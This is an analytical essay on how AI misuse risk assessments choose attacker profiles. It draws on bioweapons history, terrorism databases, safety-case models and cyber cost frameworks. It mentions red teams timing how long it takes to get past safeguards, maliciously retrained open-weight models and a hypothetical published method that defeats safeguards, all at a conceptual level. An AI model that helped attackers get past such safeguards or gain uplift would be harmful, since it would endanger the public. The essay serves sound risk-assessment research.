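DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model OpenAI had used for comparison, published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the policy sorts unreleased models into three tiers. DeepSeek can release models in the lowest tier, which are weaker than the best existing open-weight model, after ordinary tests. Models in the highest tier match or exceed the leading models in some area of risk. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports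 that DeepSeek would publish the weights of these models only if further analysis showed a sufficient margin of safety. It also reports that DeepSeek had taken the policy off its website by the following day.

Under that policy, DeepSeek would test every model intended for open release without the safeguards that protect its online service. This simulates anyone who downloads the model, a weaker attacker than the one OpenAI assumes, who has a million dollars or more for retraining. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends assuming the stronger attacker for all open-weight releases. It treats tests on maliciously retrained versions as necessary because standard tests give only a lower limit on what an attacker could get from a model.

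### What a test on the strongest attacker covers

Security engineers have long assumed a capable adversary. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the system, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later summarized the assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Designers can't choose who will attack, but a cipher that the best-equipped enemy can't break is also safe from everyone else.

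The same inference works for AI misuse if an attacker's chance of success never falls as resources rise. Suppose the best-equipped attacker, with the AI system's help, succeeds at most 2% of the time. No weaker attacker with the same system can do better than 2%, so the system cannot raise anyone's chance of success by more than two percentage points. One test on the strongest attacker therefore covers all the others, although some attacks could still succeed if enough people tried.

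The inference fails if the test shows only that the AI system adds little. A well-equipped team might succeed 90% of the time without the system and 92% with it, which is also an uplift of two points. A weaker team could still go from 5% to 60% with the same system, as the ten-step example showed on a smaller scale. In symbols, with p₀ and p₁ as before:

- If p₁ is at most 2% for the strongest attacker, then p₁ and p₁ − p₀ are at most 2% for every weaker attacker.
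- If p₁ − p₀ is at most 2% for the strongest attacker, p₁ − p₀ can be almost anything for a weaker one.

A cipher designer needs only the first of these results, because the designer only asks whether the enemy can get in. Misuse assessors often ask how much the AI system contributed, and then assuming a well-resourced attacker can be the less cautious choice. A trial that recruits only experts and finds a small uplift doesn't measure the uplift for beginners. The argument about unequal mistakes therefore supports assuming a well-resourced attacker when the question is whether an attack is feasible, but it can support assuming a weaker one when the question is uplift.

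OpenAI's study partly used the first kind of reasoning. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would probably have, which helps them estimate an "upper bound" on the uplift to novices. This is a reasonable limit on the capability of a model that a novice could produce, but a novice may not have to produce one, because skilled people can share their altered versions. Wallace and colleagues point out that "uncensored" copies of many open models are already public. They also allowed for this possibility by testing a version more capable than a novice could make.

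The altered model was worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, but a novice who starts far below both could still learn a great deal from it. To rule that out, OpenAI has to rely on its earlier judgement that o3 does not give novices meaningful help. The study's other main result is that the altered model was only slightly better than existing open-weight models, and so adds little beyond them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out differences such as how easy a model is to run or retrain, which could matter more to a novice than to the attacker they assumed.

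### Money and biological weapons

The inference also depends on success rising with resources, and the history of biological weapons gives some reason to doubt that it does. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, describes a group that failed despite impressive resources, dedicated personnel and high motivation. The results of state programmes also varied widely. Righetti takes the state spending figures below from *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which is also the source for the descriptions of the states' results.

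| Programme | Length | Estimated spending | Biological result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Several working weapons; its more ambitious research stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs, no missiles |
| Iraq | 20 years | $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
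| Aum Shinrikyo | About 6 years | $60 million on all weapons of mass destruction | No known casualties |

Spending was relevant, since the two programmes that spent the most were also the only ones to produce working weapons. But the Soviet Union spent 50 times as much as the United States, and its results were nowhere near 50 times as great. The figure for Aum also overstates what the sect spent on its failed biological programme, because it includes chemical and other weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts the biological part at about $10 million.

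In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) attributes such results to intangible obstacles to the spread of knowledge, which constrained South Africa and Aum just as they did larger programmes. Much of the necessary skill comes from practice and from working alongside people who already have it. A roundtable on the book in ISSF, a forum for security scholars, lists conditions that affect whether a programme can use its knowledge, including whether its managers rule by trust or tyranny and whether its specialists' skills complement each other. Secrecy makes it harder to share and use knowledge because it restricts who can talk to whom.

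Aum had several of these problems. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in a related field but lacked practical experience with the organisms involved. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig as saying that such work requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Bleek describes managers with short attention spans and little interest in technical difficulties, and the sect moved to mass production without evidence that it had made anything dangerous. When police arrested the three leaders in 1990, the sect took it as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

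If a rich but badly run group can perform worse than a small competent one, a test that gives its attacker only a large budget does not show the most that other attackers could achieve. Supporters of the well-resourced profile can keep their inference only if they define the strongest attacker as the one most likely to succeed, which means giving the test team relevant skill, good management and time to practise as well as money. Aum's failure is then evidence against profiles based on budget alone. It is weaker evidence that well-resourced attackers are harmless, because Bleek attributes the failure as much to the sect's bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task, and thinks later groups may be less inept. Aum also kept trying after repeated failures and eventually killed people with chemical weapons.

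AI may also be able to supply what Aum lacked. Righetti describes two ways a future system might help. As a "lab coach", it would teach specialised skills and help people work out why an experiment had failed. As an "ops coach", it would help them design and carry out a complicated plan over several months. An organisation with plenty of money but poor skills might then gain more from AI than a penniless amateur, who cannot pay for the work, or a competent state programme, which already knows how to do it.

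An AI system would probably have to help with several problems at once to make such a group dangerous. Bleek thinks that Aum would have met further obstacles even if it had overcome the first. Suppose a group faces four independent obstacles and has a 10% chance of getting past each. Its chance of getting past all four is 0.01%. An AI system that removed one obstacle completely would raise this only to 0.1%, but one that gave the group a 50% chance at each of the four would raise it to about 6% (author's arithmetic). There may also have been obstacles that advice could not have helped Aum overcome. The sect revived its biological programme in 1992 apparently on its leader's whim, and a leader who ignored his own scientists could also have ignored an AI system.

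Neither RAND's scale of attackers nor Righetti's has a level for a group with tens of millions of dollars but without the necessary skills. On both scales, groups with that much money also have large teams of trained people. An evaluator who assumed such a team would measure how much AI helps people who are already skilled, and could miss a large uplift for a group that has the money but not the skills.

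## The case for assuming an attacker of ordinary means

Few would-be attackers resemble Aum Shinrikyo. Supporters of the ordinary profile argue that most have little money, skill or patience, and that the few capable ones could often manage without AI. If so, AI helps weak attackers most, and a developer that wants to know what its safeguards achieve should assess those attackers first.

A safeguard on an AI system can prevent only attacks that depend on that system. If a developer blocks the well-equipped team from the earlier example, which succeeds 92% of the time with AI and 90% without it, the safeguard prevents only 2 of 92 successes. For the science graduates in Righetti's hypothetical case, whose success in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11%, the same safeguard would prevent 10 of 11. The share of successes that a completely effective safeguard prevents is:

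(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1 / uplift ratio

This share is about 2% for the team and 91% for the graduates (author's arithmetic). The uplift ratio therefore indicates how much an attacker's success depends on the AI system.

### The marginal-risk argument

The argument from marginal risk goes back to a debate about open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that of closed models or older technologies such as web search. They proposed that every assessment should take six steps:

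1. Identify the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the additional risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. For example, researchers could show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet.

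Two examples from Kapoor and colleagues show how the attacker's resources affect the result. Sophisticated hackers already had automated tools for finding software vulnerabilities, and defenders could use such tools too, so they judged the marginal risk of hacking low. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people because open models made these much easier to create without the expertise that Photoshop users had long relied on, and many of the models run on a laptop or phone. The judgement about hacking came more than two years before Claude Mythos Preview, so it is no longer a guide to what AI adds to hacking.

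Others soon took up the argument. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarised the six steps within months. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) divided the assessment of misuse into three questions: whether a system can do the harmful task, how well it does so compared with other methods, and whether people use it that way in practice. Testing with a well-resourced attacker mainly answers the first question. Supporters of the ordinary profile care more about the other two, because a system that can do a harmful task can still be of little use to the people who want to do it.

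In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* restated the argument, concluding that an open model adds minimal risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also noted that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline. It added that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users may later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

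None of this requires an assessor to assume an ordinary attacker. Marginal risk covers all attackers, and Kapoor and colleagues ask assessors to specify the attacker without recommending one. The argument supports assuming an ordinary attacker only if capable attackers gain little from AI. That seems true of fake images, which experts could already make, but it would not be true of a system that gave experts a capability they lacked.

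### Room for improvement

Righetti chose to model lone biological attackers for a similar reason, since AI has the most room to improve their chances. Righetti drew partly on a 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues, in which twelve experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success, highly skilled individuals 55–75% and somewhat capable groups 40–50%. On these figures, an AI system that made success certain would less than double a highly skilled individual's chance but multiply a novice's by at least 20 (author's arithmetic).

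However, novices with room to improve may still not improve, since they may be unable to follow advice that an expert could use at once. The case for concentrating on novices is strong if Rose and colleagues' experts are right about skilled individuals. It is weaker if Righetti is right that biologists with a doctorate have only a 20% chance of completing the laboratory work without AI, because that lower estimate leaves experts much more room to improve.

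### The record of non-state attackers

Most of the evidence on how real attackers fare comes from the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains this record of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) plots and attacks since 1990, nearly all of them ideologically motivated. Righetti used a 2024 version to calculate how often attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon succeeded.

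| Attempts to obtain a weapon | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 263 of 581 | 45% |
| By individuals | 21 of 82 | 26% |
| Biological weapons | 26 of 130 | 20% |
| Biological weapons, by individuals | 10 of 48 | 21% |

Individuals succeeded much less often than average, which fits the view that ordinary attackers are weak. But among those who wanted biological weapons, individuals did about as well as everyone else, who succeeded in 16 of 82 cases, or 20% (author's arithmetic). Biological weapons seem to have been difficult for groups too.

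The numbers are small, and only 13 of the 48 cases involved anything other than a toxin (a poison made by a living thing). Toxins do not spread from person to person, so obtaining one does not show that someone can start an epidemic.

Many attackers who obtain a weapon also fail to kill anyone with it. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, START's report on a slightly later version of the database, counted 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Only 65 of them are known to have caused deaths from the weapon's effects. Attackers used a biological agent in 28 of the 284, and the only biological agents they have used since 2011 are toxins.

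Binder concludes that these attackers "generally lack significant chemical or biological skills or experience", which is close to what supporters of the ordinary profile assume. The data on education are less clear. A second START database covers 541 individual attackers but records education for only 148, of whom 54, more than a third, had some postgraduate education. The share among all 541 could be much lower if news reports tend to mention education only when it is unusual.

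Some attackers with little education have killed many people. Twelve individuals in the second database each killed at least five people, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. For attacks like theirs, an ordinary attacker's baseline may be well above zero, so AI may add less.

Lone attackers also often give themselves away. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, studied 120 of them from across Europe and found that they had often announced their intentions. *Lone actor terrorist attack planning and preparation*, a 2018 study of 55 lone attackers, found that they were generally poor at keeping their plans secret and usually revealed their motives or abilities months or years ahead. Estimates of how many leak information depend on what counts as a leak. Righetti cites two studies in which 21% and 26% shared details of their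 plans or specific intentions, and a third in which 76% leaked something.

These leaks do not always lead to a quick arrest. In another study that Righetti cites, lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days from their first preparations to their arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups, although it is unclear how much illegal activity they engaged in during that time. AI could also give attackers fewer occasions to leak. Righetti notes that an attacker who asks professionals for help may alert the authorities. An attacker who asks an AI system avoids that risk, unless the developer monitors how people use it.

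### What the record misses

START relies entirely on public sources, so it misses plots that nobody reported, including some by people who gave up without telling anyone. Binder knows of 32 abandoned plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons, and thinks other conventional attackers may also have considered chemical or biological weapons first.

Authorities do not publicise every plot they stop. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving one poison in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. But some experts Righetti consulted were convinced that more than ten people a year tried to use it.

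The database also leaves out most attackers without an ideological motive. Individuals account for only 14% of its events, but 87% of the 71 events in a separate START database of criminal cases. An assessor who used only the main database would underestimate how many attackers act alone.

Unrecorded failures make the success rate look too high. If START had recorded every success by an individual seeking a biological weapon but only one in 30 failures, the true success rate would be under 1% instead of 21% (author's arithmetic). This would support the claim that most would-be attackers are weak, and would also mean AI could help many more people than the record suggests.

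Other features of the data make the success rate look too low. War on the Rocks explains that START can count a group as having a plot if it only discussed whether to seek a weapon, so some of the groups counted as failures may never have seriously tried. By contrast, a narrower count cited by Righetti found 14 cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons in the twentieth century, and in eight of them the terrorists acquired one.

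Studies of leaks have a similar problem. Goldstein and Sastry warn of selection effects when researchers observe behaviour that people try to keep secret. Someone who told nobody and then gave up would not appear in a study of known attackers, so these studies probably overstate how often would-be attackers reveal their plans.

### Large ratios and few successes

Even a tenfold uplift may add very little harm if the baseline chance of success is very low. In Righetti's hypothetical case, people without a relevant degree become ten times as likely to succeed, but 99% of them still fail. If the baseline were 0.001%, the same uplift would add less than one success per 10,000 attempts (author's arithmetic). The "five times" rule from the ten-step example would apply in both cases, and researchers and other legitimate users would bear part of the burden.

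Very low baselines are also hard to measure. If 1% of novices can complete a task without AI, a control group of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no successes (author's arithmetic), in which case evaluators cannot calculate an uplift ratio. They can set an easier task, such as writing a plan, but a large uplift in planning may not carry over to the laboratory.

Righetti's analysis supports part of this objection. Because most novices would probably give up within months, Righetti thinks AI would have to speed up their work substantially to have a large effect, and calls this a comparatively high threshold.

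Supporters of the ordinary profile reply that low success rates can still lead to many successful attacks if enough people try. If each attacker has a 1% chance of success, 2,000 attackers would succeed 20 times on average, as often as 40 attackers with a 50% chance each (author's arithmetic). Righetti estimates that the world has more than 100 times as many science graduates as laboratory biologists with the necessary money, although hardly anyone in either group would attempt an attack.

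Fake sexual images show how harm can add up when a tool is easy to use. Kapoor and colleagues cite a Telegram bot that people used to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women before today's open models existed. But each image did some harm by itself, whereas thousands of failed attempts to make a biological weapon may harm nobody.

Repeated attempts can also make up for a low success rate. An attacker with a 2% chance per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if the attempts are independent. They often won't be, because a novice who lacks an essential skill may fail for the same reason every time. Retrying is also more practical in hacking, where another attempt may take almost no time or money, than in laboratory work that takes months.

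The uplift ratio does not include the number of attackers or attempts. Anyone who relies on this reply therefore has to estimate both, and a threshold based on the ratio alone cannot distinguish a serious danger from a negligible one.

### When beginners gain nothing

A test on beginners can miss a large uplift for experts, and the reverse is also true. Suppose an attack has two stages and an AI system helps only with the second, where it raises the chance of success from 20% to 80%. If beginners have a 1% chance of completing the first stage and experts have a 90% chance, the system raises the overall chance of success from 0.2% to 0.8% for beginners and from 18% to 72% for experts.

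| Attacker | Whole attack without AI | Whole attack with AI | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4 | 0.6 points |
| Expert | 18% | 72% | 4 | 54 points |

In a trial with 50 beginners in each group, there is about a 60% chance that nobody in either group would succeed (author's arithmetic). In that case, the evaluators would find no uplift, although the same system would make experts four times as likely to succeed. They could detect the effect by giving participants a completed first stage and testing only the second.

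If half the beginners in a trial complete an attack with an AI system's help, experts with the same system should succeed at least as often, as long as greater skill never lowers the chance of success. A trial on beginners can therefore show that an attack is feasible for experts, but can't show that it is infeasible. It also can't show how much of the experts' success would be due to AI, since they might have managed without it.

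Binder found that sophisticated attempts to obtain or use biological agents were extremely rare and occurred only in criminal cases involving insiders. A trial on beginners would not represent those insiders' access and experience.

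## The case for modelling the whole range of attackers

Supporters of modelling the whole range of attackers think an assessor shouldn't choose a single type, because a test on one type can miss what another gains. The people who might misuse an AI system range from impatient amateurs to state programmes, and the expected harm is the total across all of them.

An assessor who takes this view estimates the system's effect on each type of attacker, weights it by how many attempts that type makes and how much damage a success would do, and adds up the results. If the system changes only the chance of success, the calculation is:

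marginal risk = sum over attacker types of [attempts per year × (p₁ − p₀) × damage per success]

The well-resourced attacker and the ordinary attacker are then two terms in one sum. Righetti's estimate for biology and SaferAI's cyber models both include the number of attackers.

### Attackers who invest different amounts of time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a calculation for one group of attackers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. In the paper, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm, and wants to show that its safeguards keep the expected damage low enough.

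The model's attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. These attackers are similar in skill and money but differ in persistence, so the model covers only part of the range. A developer could repeat the calculation for experts or funded groups.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Experts estimate how long attackers keep trying. The function f(t) describes how attackers are spread over every possible amount of time t.
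2. Experts estimate the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds without the assistant.
3. They use tests of the assistant's abilities to estimate the same chance with it.
4. The developer multiplies the chance of success at each t by the share of attackers who invest that much time, and adds up the results. This gives the average chance of success per attempt.
5. The developer multiplies the average by the number of attempts a year, a, and the expected damage per success, D.

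For either case, with p(t) as the chance of success, the expected damage per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with and without the assistant and takes the difference. Clymer and colleagues call this difference uplift, but it is closer to marginal risk because it is a difference in expected damage. Here it covers only novices.

The model represents safeguards as a delay. The developer hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards and measures how long the team needs to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The model adds this time to the attacker's project. If the safeguards add five months, an attacker who has six months achieves only what one month with an unguarded assistant would have allowed.

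### An example with three types of attacker

In a hypothetical example, attackers put in one, six or 24 months. The last column shows how much each type of attacker adds to the average uplift (author's arithmetic).

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift | Added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | Undefined | 1 point | 0.6 points |
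| 6 months | 30% | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points | 2.4 points |
| 24 months | 10% | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points | 1.0 point |
| All | 100% | 3.6% | 7.6% | 2.1 | 4 points | 4.0 points |

An assessor who tested only the most persistent attacker would report that AI makes success 1.3 times as likely. One who tested only the typical attacker would report a rise in the chance of success from zero to 1%, so could not calculate a ratio. Across all attackers, AI makes success 2.1 times as likely. Most of the extra successes come from the six-month attackers, whom neither assessor would test.

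Averages also need their own thresholds. In the ten-step example, one regulator requires stronger safeguards when AI makes success five times as likely, and the other when AI adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. The six-month attackers just meet the first rule and the 24-month attackers just meet the second, but the average meets neither. Clymer and colleagues instead set the limit on expected damage per year. This responds to SaferAI's objection that capability thresholds never measure risk.

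Whether an AI system stays within a limit on damage depends partly on conditions outside the system, such as how many attacks people attempt. Suppose the limit is the damage from five additional successful attacks a year. With 100 attempts a year, the system in the example adds four successes and stays within the limit, but with 150 attempts the same system adds six and exceeds it (author's arithmetic).

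If a safeguard in this example delays everyone who uses the assistant by five months, the six-month attackers have a 1% chance of success with it, less than the 2% they would have without it, so they gain nothing by using it. The 24-month attackers still have 19 months left. A developer who tested the safeguard only against impatient attackers would overestimate how much protection it gives.

Clymer and colleagues also use the variation in how much time attackers spend to estimate how quickly a developer must react. In one simulation, someone publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards at once. Because attempts take time, expected damage does not exceed the limit until three months later, so a developer who responds within one month is early enough. This result depends on the simulation's settings, and they acknowledge that this kind of argument is hard to make for attacks that need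 only a few requests.

### A fixed number of attempts

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make each of them cautious:

- A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed.
- A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The AI system affects risk only through the time an attack requires.
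- Safeguards slow attackers down but do not change which requests they make or in what order.
- Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and would gain little from more.

Fixing the number of attempts leaves out one of the main ways AI could increase harm, which is by encouraging more people to try. If AI also raised the number of attempts in the example from 100 to 150 a year, expected successes would rise from 3.6 to 11.4, or 3.2 times as many instead of 2.1.

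The model also keeps attackers' time the same whether or not they have the assistant, but people who make progress may persist for longer. If half of the one-month attackers continued for six months because the assistant was helping them, the average chance of success with the assistant would be 10.3% instead of 7.6% (author's arithmetic). Both changes would raise the estimate, so keeping these inputs fixed is cautious only if the developer sets them high from the start.

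### Probabilities instead of cut-offs

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, criticises companies for treating thresholds as yes-or-no points, so that a model just below the line counts as safe. It also objects that many thresholds do not specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model, which could lead a company to test without experts and underestimate the risk.

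The companies that specify a type of cyberattacker choose different ones. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Microsoft's highest level covers both a low-skilled attacker and a well-resourced expert.

Jackson and colleagues recommend *Bayesian networks*, diagrams of linked probabilities. Each variable in the network has several possible states, with a probability for each, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. In their illustration for phishing, the variables include the attacker's profile, the AI's command of language, how credible the message is and how often defences detect it. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to pick one attacker. If the network gives each profile a probability, the overall chance of success is:

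P(success) = sum over profiles of [P(profile) × P(success, given that profile)]

This is the same weighted average as in the three-attacker example. An evaluator can also use the network in reverse, to work out the likely causes of an outcome. In the example, if an attack has succeeded without AI, there is an 83% chance that a 24-month attacker carried it out. With AI, that chance falls to 53%, and the chance that it was a six-month attacker rises from 17% to 39% (author's arithmetic). If less persistent attackers accounted for a growing share of successes, that would therefore be some evidence that AI was helping them.

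Evidence on phishing shows why risk calculations should include the attacker's profile. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Human experts did about as well as the AI. An attacker who would otherwise send traditional phishing emails could get more than four times as many clicks by using the AI, while an expert would mainly save time.

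Jackson and colleagues suggest that a finished network could give the probability that risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, but they don't build one or propose a numerical limit. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as intolerable, which they describe as "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

### Separate tests for each type of attacker

These calculations need a success rate for each type of attacker, but most trials cover only one type. In August 2026 CSIS recommended that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinate tests with other agencies, national laboratories and independent experts. The tests would compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without a model.

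CSIS gives nuclear weapons as a case where the results could differ sharply. A test on novices would probably find no progress towards a weapon, because they lack the materials and facilities. But AI might help a state that already has scientists, industry and civilian nuclear plants, according to a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that CSIS cites.

The upper tiers would be difficult to test because evaluators can recruit students and professional biologists, but not a hostile state's weapons programme. CSIS also accepts that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories. Estimates for states would therefore rest largely on expert judgement, or on small teams standing in for much larger ones.

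Tiered tests also do not show how many attackers each tier contains. If a model raised novices' success rate by one percentage point and experts' by ten, novices would add more successes only if they made more than ten times as many attempts as experts. Without knowing the size of each tier and how often its members attempt attacks, a company could publish four accurate test results and still not know whether the total risk was acceptable.

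### The cost of an attack

Another proposal is to measure the resources an attack requires before asking who has them. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could greatly reduce the resources needed for the most demanding stages of an attack. Finding an unknown vulnerability can take an expert months, and requirements like this have largely limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

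They compare their method to the measurement of inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of goods, and evaluators would track the cost of a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks that they update as attackers' habits change. The method has four stages:

1. Choose the attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues selected seven typical patterns after analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
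2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most, using records of past incidents and experts' estimates.
3. Test how much AI reduces the cost of each bottleneck. The measures include the time required, the success rate, the expertise needed and how easily the AI can repeat the task on many targets.
4. Combine the results into a score for the model's effect on costs.

An evaluator who measures the cost of an attack can compare it with any attacker's budget, so they can wait until after the test to decide which budgets to consider. Suppose that of 100 would-be attackers, 60 have $10,000, 30 have $200,000 and 10 have $5 million. If AI reduces the cost of an attack from $1 million to $100,000, the number who can afford it rises from 10 to 40. If AI reduces the cost of a different attack from $100 million to $10 million, still none of them can afford it (author's arithmetic).

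A threshold based only on a tenfold saving would treat both cases alike. Google's framework had such a threshold for part of 2025. Jackson and colleagues report that the AI company Magic has a similar one, which covers help that makes certain attacks at least ten times cheaper for an expert. Another of Magic's conditions comes closer to a full profile. It is met if a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

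Evaluators who measure cost still have to make assumptions about the attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that cost estimates are subjective and depend on context. An AI system that replaces a hired expert saves a novice the expert's fee but saves the expert nothing, so the evaluator must decide whose costs to compare. Cost is also a better guide in hacking, where criminals sell tools and services, than in biology, where Aum's money could not make up for its lack of practical skill.

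### Guessed weights and false precision

Critics of whole-range models object that nobody knows how many attackers of each type there are. Terrorism databases miss unreported plots and most people who give up early. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Jackson and colleagues add that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate some threats to increase demand for their products.

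Supporters can reply that an assessor who picks one attacker is also guessing, because basing a decision about total risk on one profile amounts to giving that profile a weight of 100% and all others zero. This reply is fair when a company uses the result to judge overall risk, but it doesn't apply to a trial that reports only how much its own participants improved, since that finding doesn't depend on weights.

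How much a wrong guess matters depends on what the assessor wants to know. The next table keeps the success rates from the three-attacker example and changes only the shares (author's arithmetic).

| Share investing 1, 6 and 24 months | Average success without AI | Average success with AI | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 18%, 2% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 3.5 | 2.4 points |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 3.6% | 7.6% | 2.1 | 4.0 points |
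| 40%, 30%, 30% | 9.6% | 15.4% | 1.6 | 5.8 points |

As the share of persistent attackers grows, the uplift ratio falls but the absolute uplift rises. An assessor who was unsure about the shares could not be confident about either figure, but would still know that the average absolute uplift must be between one and ten points, the smallest and largest gains of any attacker type.

No similar limit applies to the number of attempts or the damage per success. Expected damage is proportional to both, so an estimate of attempts that is ten times too high makes the result ten times too high. But these errors cancel out if the developer only wants to know which of two safeguards reduces risk more, provided both face the same attackers. Whole-range models are therefore more trustworthy for comparing safeguards than for showing that risk is below a fixed level, which is the aim of the developer Clymer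 and colleagues describe.

A related objection is that precise figures make guesses look like knowledge. Jackson and colleagues reply that a network gives a range of probabilities instead of a single score, and that analysts have used such networks where data are scarce, as in studies of ship collisions and chemical accidents. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but they advise caution when the result depends heavily on the model's details. They also warn that making every estimate cautious risks "crying wolf".

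A range prevents false confidence only if it includes the main sources of error. The comparison with accidents, such as those at a chemical plant, also has a weakness, because attackers can study a safety system and look for a way round it.

### Attackers who adapt

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) encountered this problem when it assessed the risk of biological terrorism in 2006. It used an *event tree*, a diagram that begins with a group's decision to attack and branches at each later step, such as the choice of target. Experts estimated the probability of each branch. The department then multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the results with estimates of the damage to rank 28 biological agents.

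In 2008, a committee convened by the US National Academies concluded that the department should not base decisions on the method until the department had corrected its flaws. The committee's central objection was that terrorists observe defences and choose their attacks accordingly, so the department should derive the probability of each choice from the analysis instead of having experts supply it at the start. The committee also found that the department's models of disease spread were more detailed than the available data could support.

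Five of the committee's members, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to make the argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They wrote that experts would have assigned small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as a weapon. Multiplying those probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

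The example is a weaker objection to event trees than it seems. A specific attack can be very unlikely even when the total risk is high. A tree with 1,000 separate attacks, each with a 0.01% chance, has a total chance of 10% (author's arithmetic). An assessor would be wrong to dismiss each attack individually, or to assign probability to options that a well-informed attacker would reject.

The same problem can affect AI assessments. Suppose 80% of attackers use a method that works 10% of the time, and 20% use one that works 5% of the time. An AI system raises the second method's success rate to 30% and does not improve the first. If attackers keep to their old methods, the average success rate rises from 9% to 14%. If they all discover the change and switch, it rises to 30% (author's arithmetic). A risk model that keeps the 80/20 split fixed would leave out most of that increase.

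The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, compares three alternatives. The first is a decision tree in which the attacker always picks the option with the highest expected damage. In the second, the defender invests first, the attacker sees those investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage. The third uses game theory. The committee calls the second "very conservative" because the defender must prepare for the worst possible attacks, but considers this good management.

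In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) called this approach "worst-case based planning". It objected mainly that the committee's attacker always knows which choices will cause the most harm, which even the US government cannot always predict after years of modelling. The department said its analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. It also polled outside experts and concluded that specialists disagreed about the method.

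The department was right that attackers make mistakes, as Aum's record shows, but its claim that analysts had already allowed for attackers' choices is less convincing. Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers research their options before they decide, so they may act on different probabilities from those of the defender's experts, even if the experts are well trained and unbiased. AI could widen this gap if it helps attackers compare plans, and an estimate made before a model's release may not include that effect.

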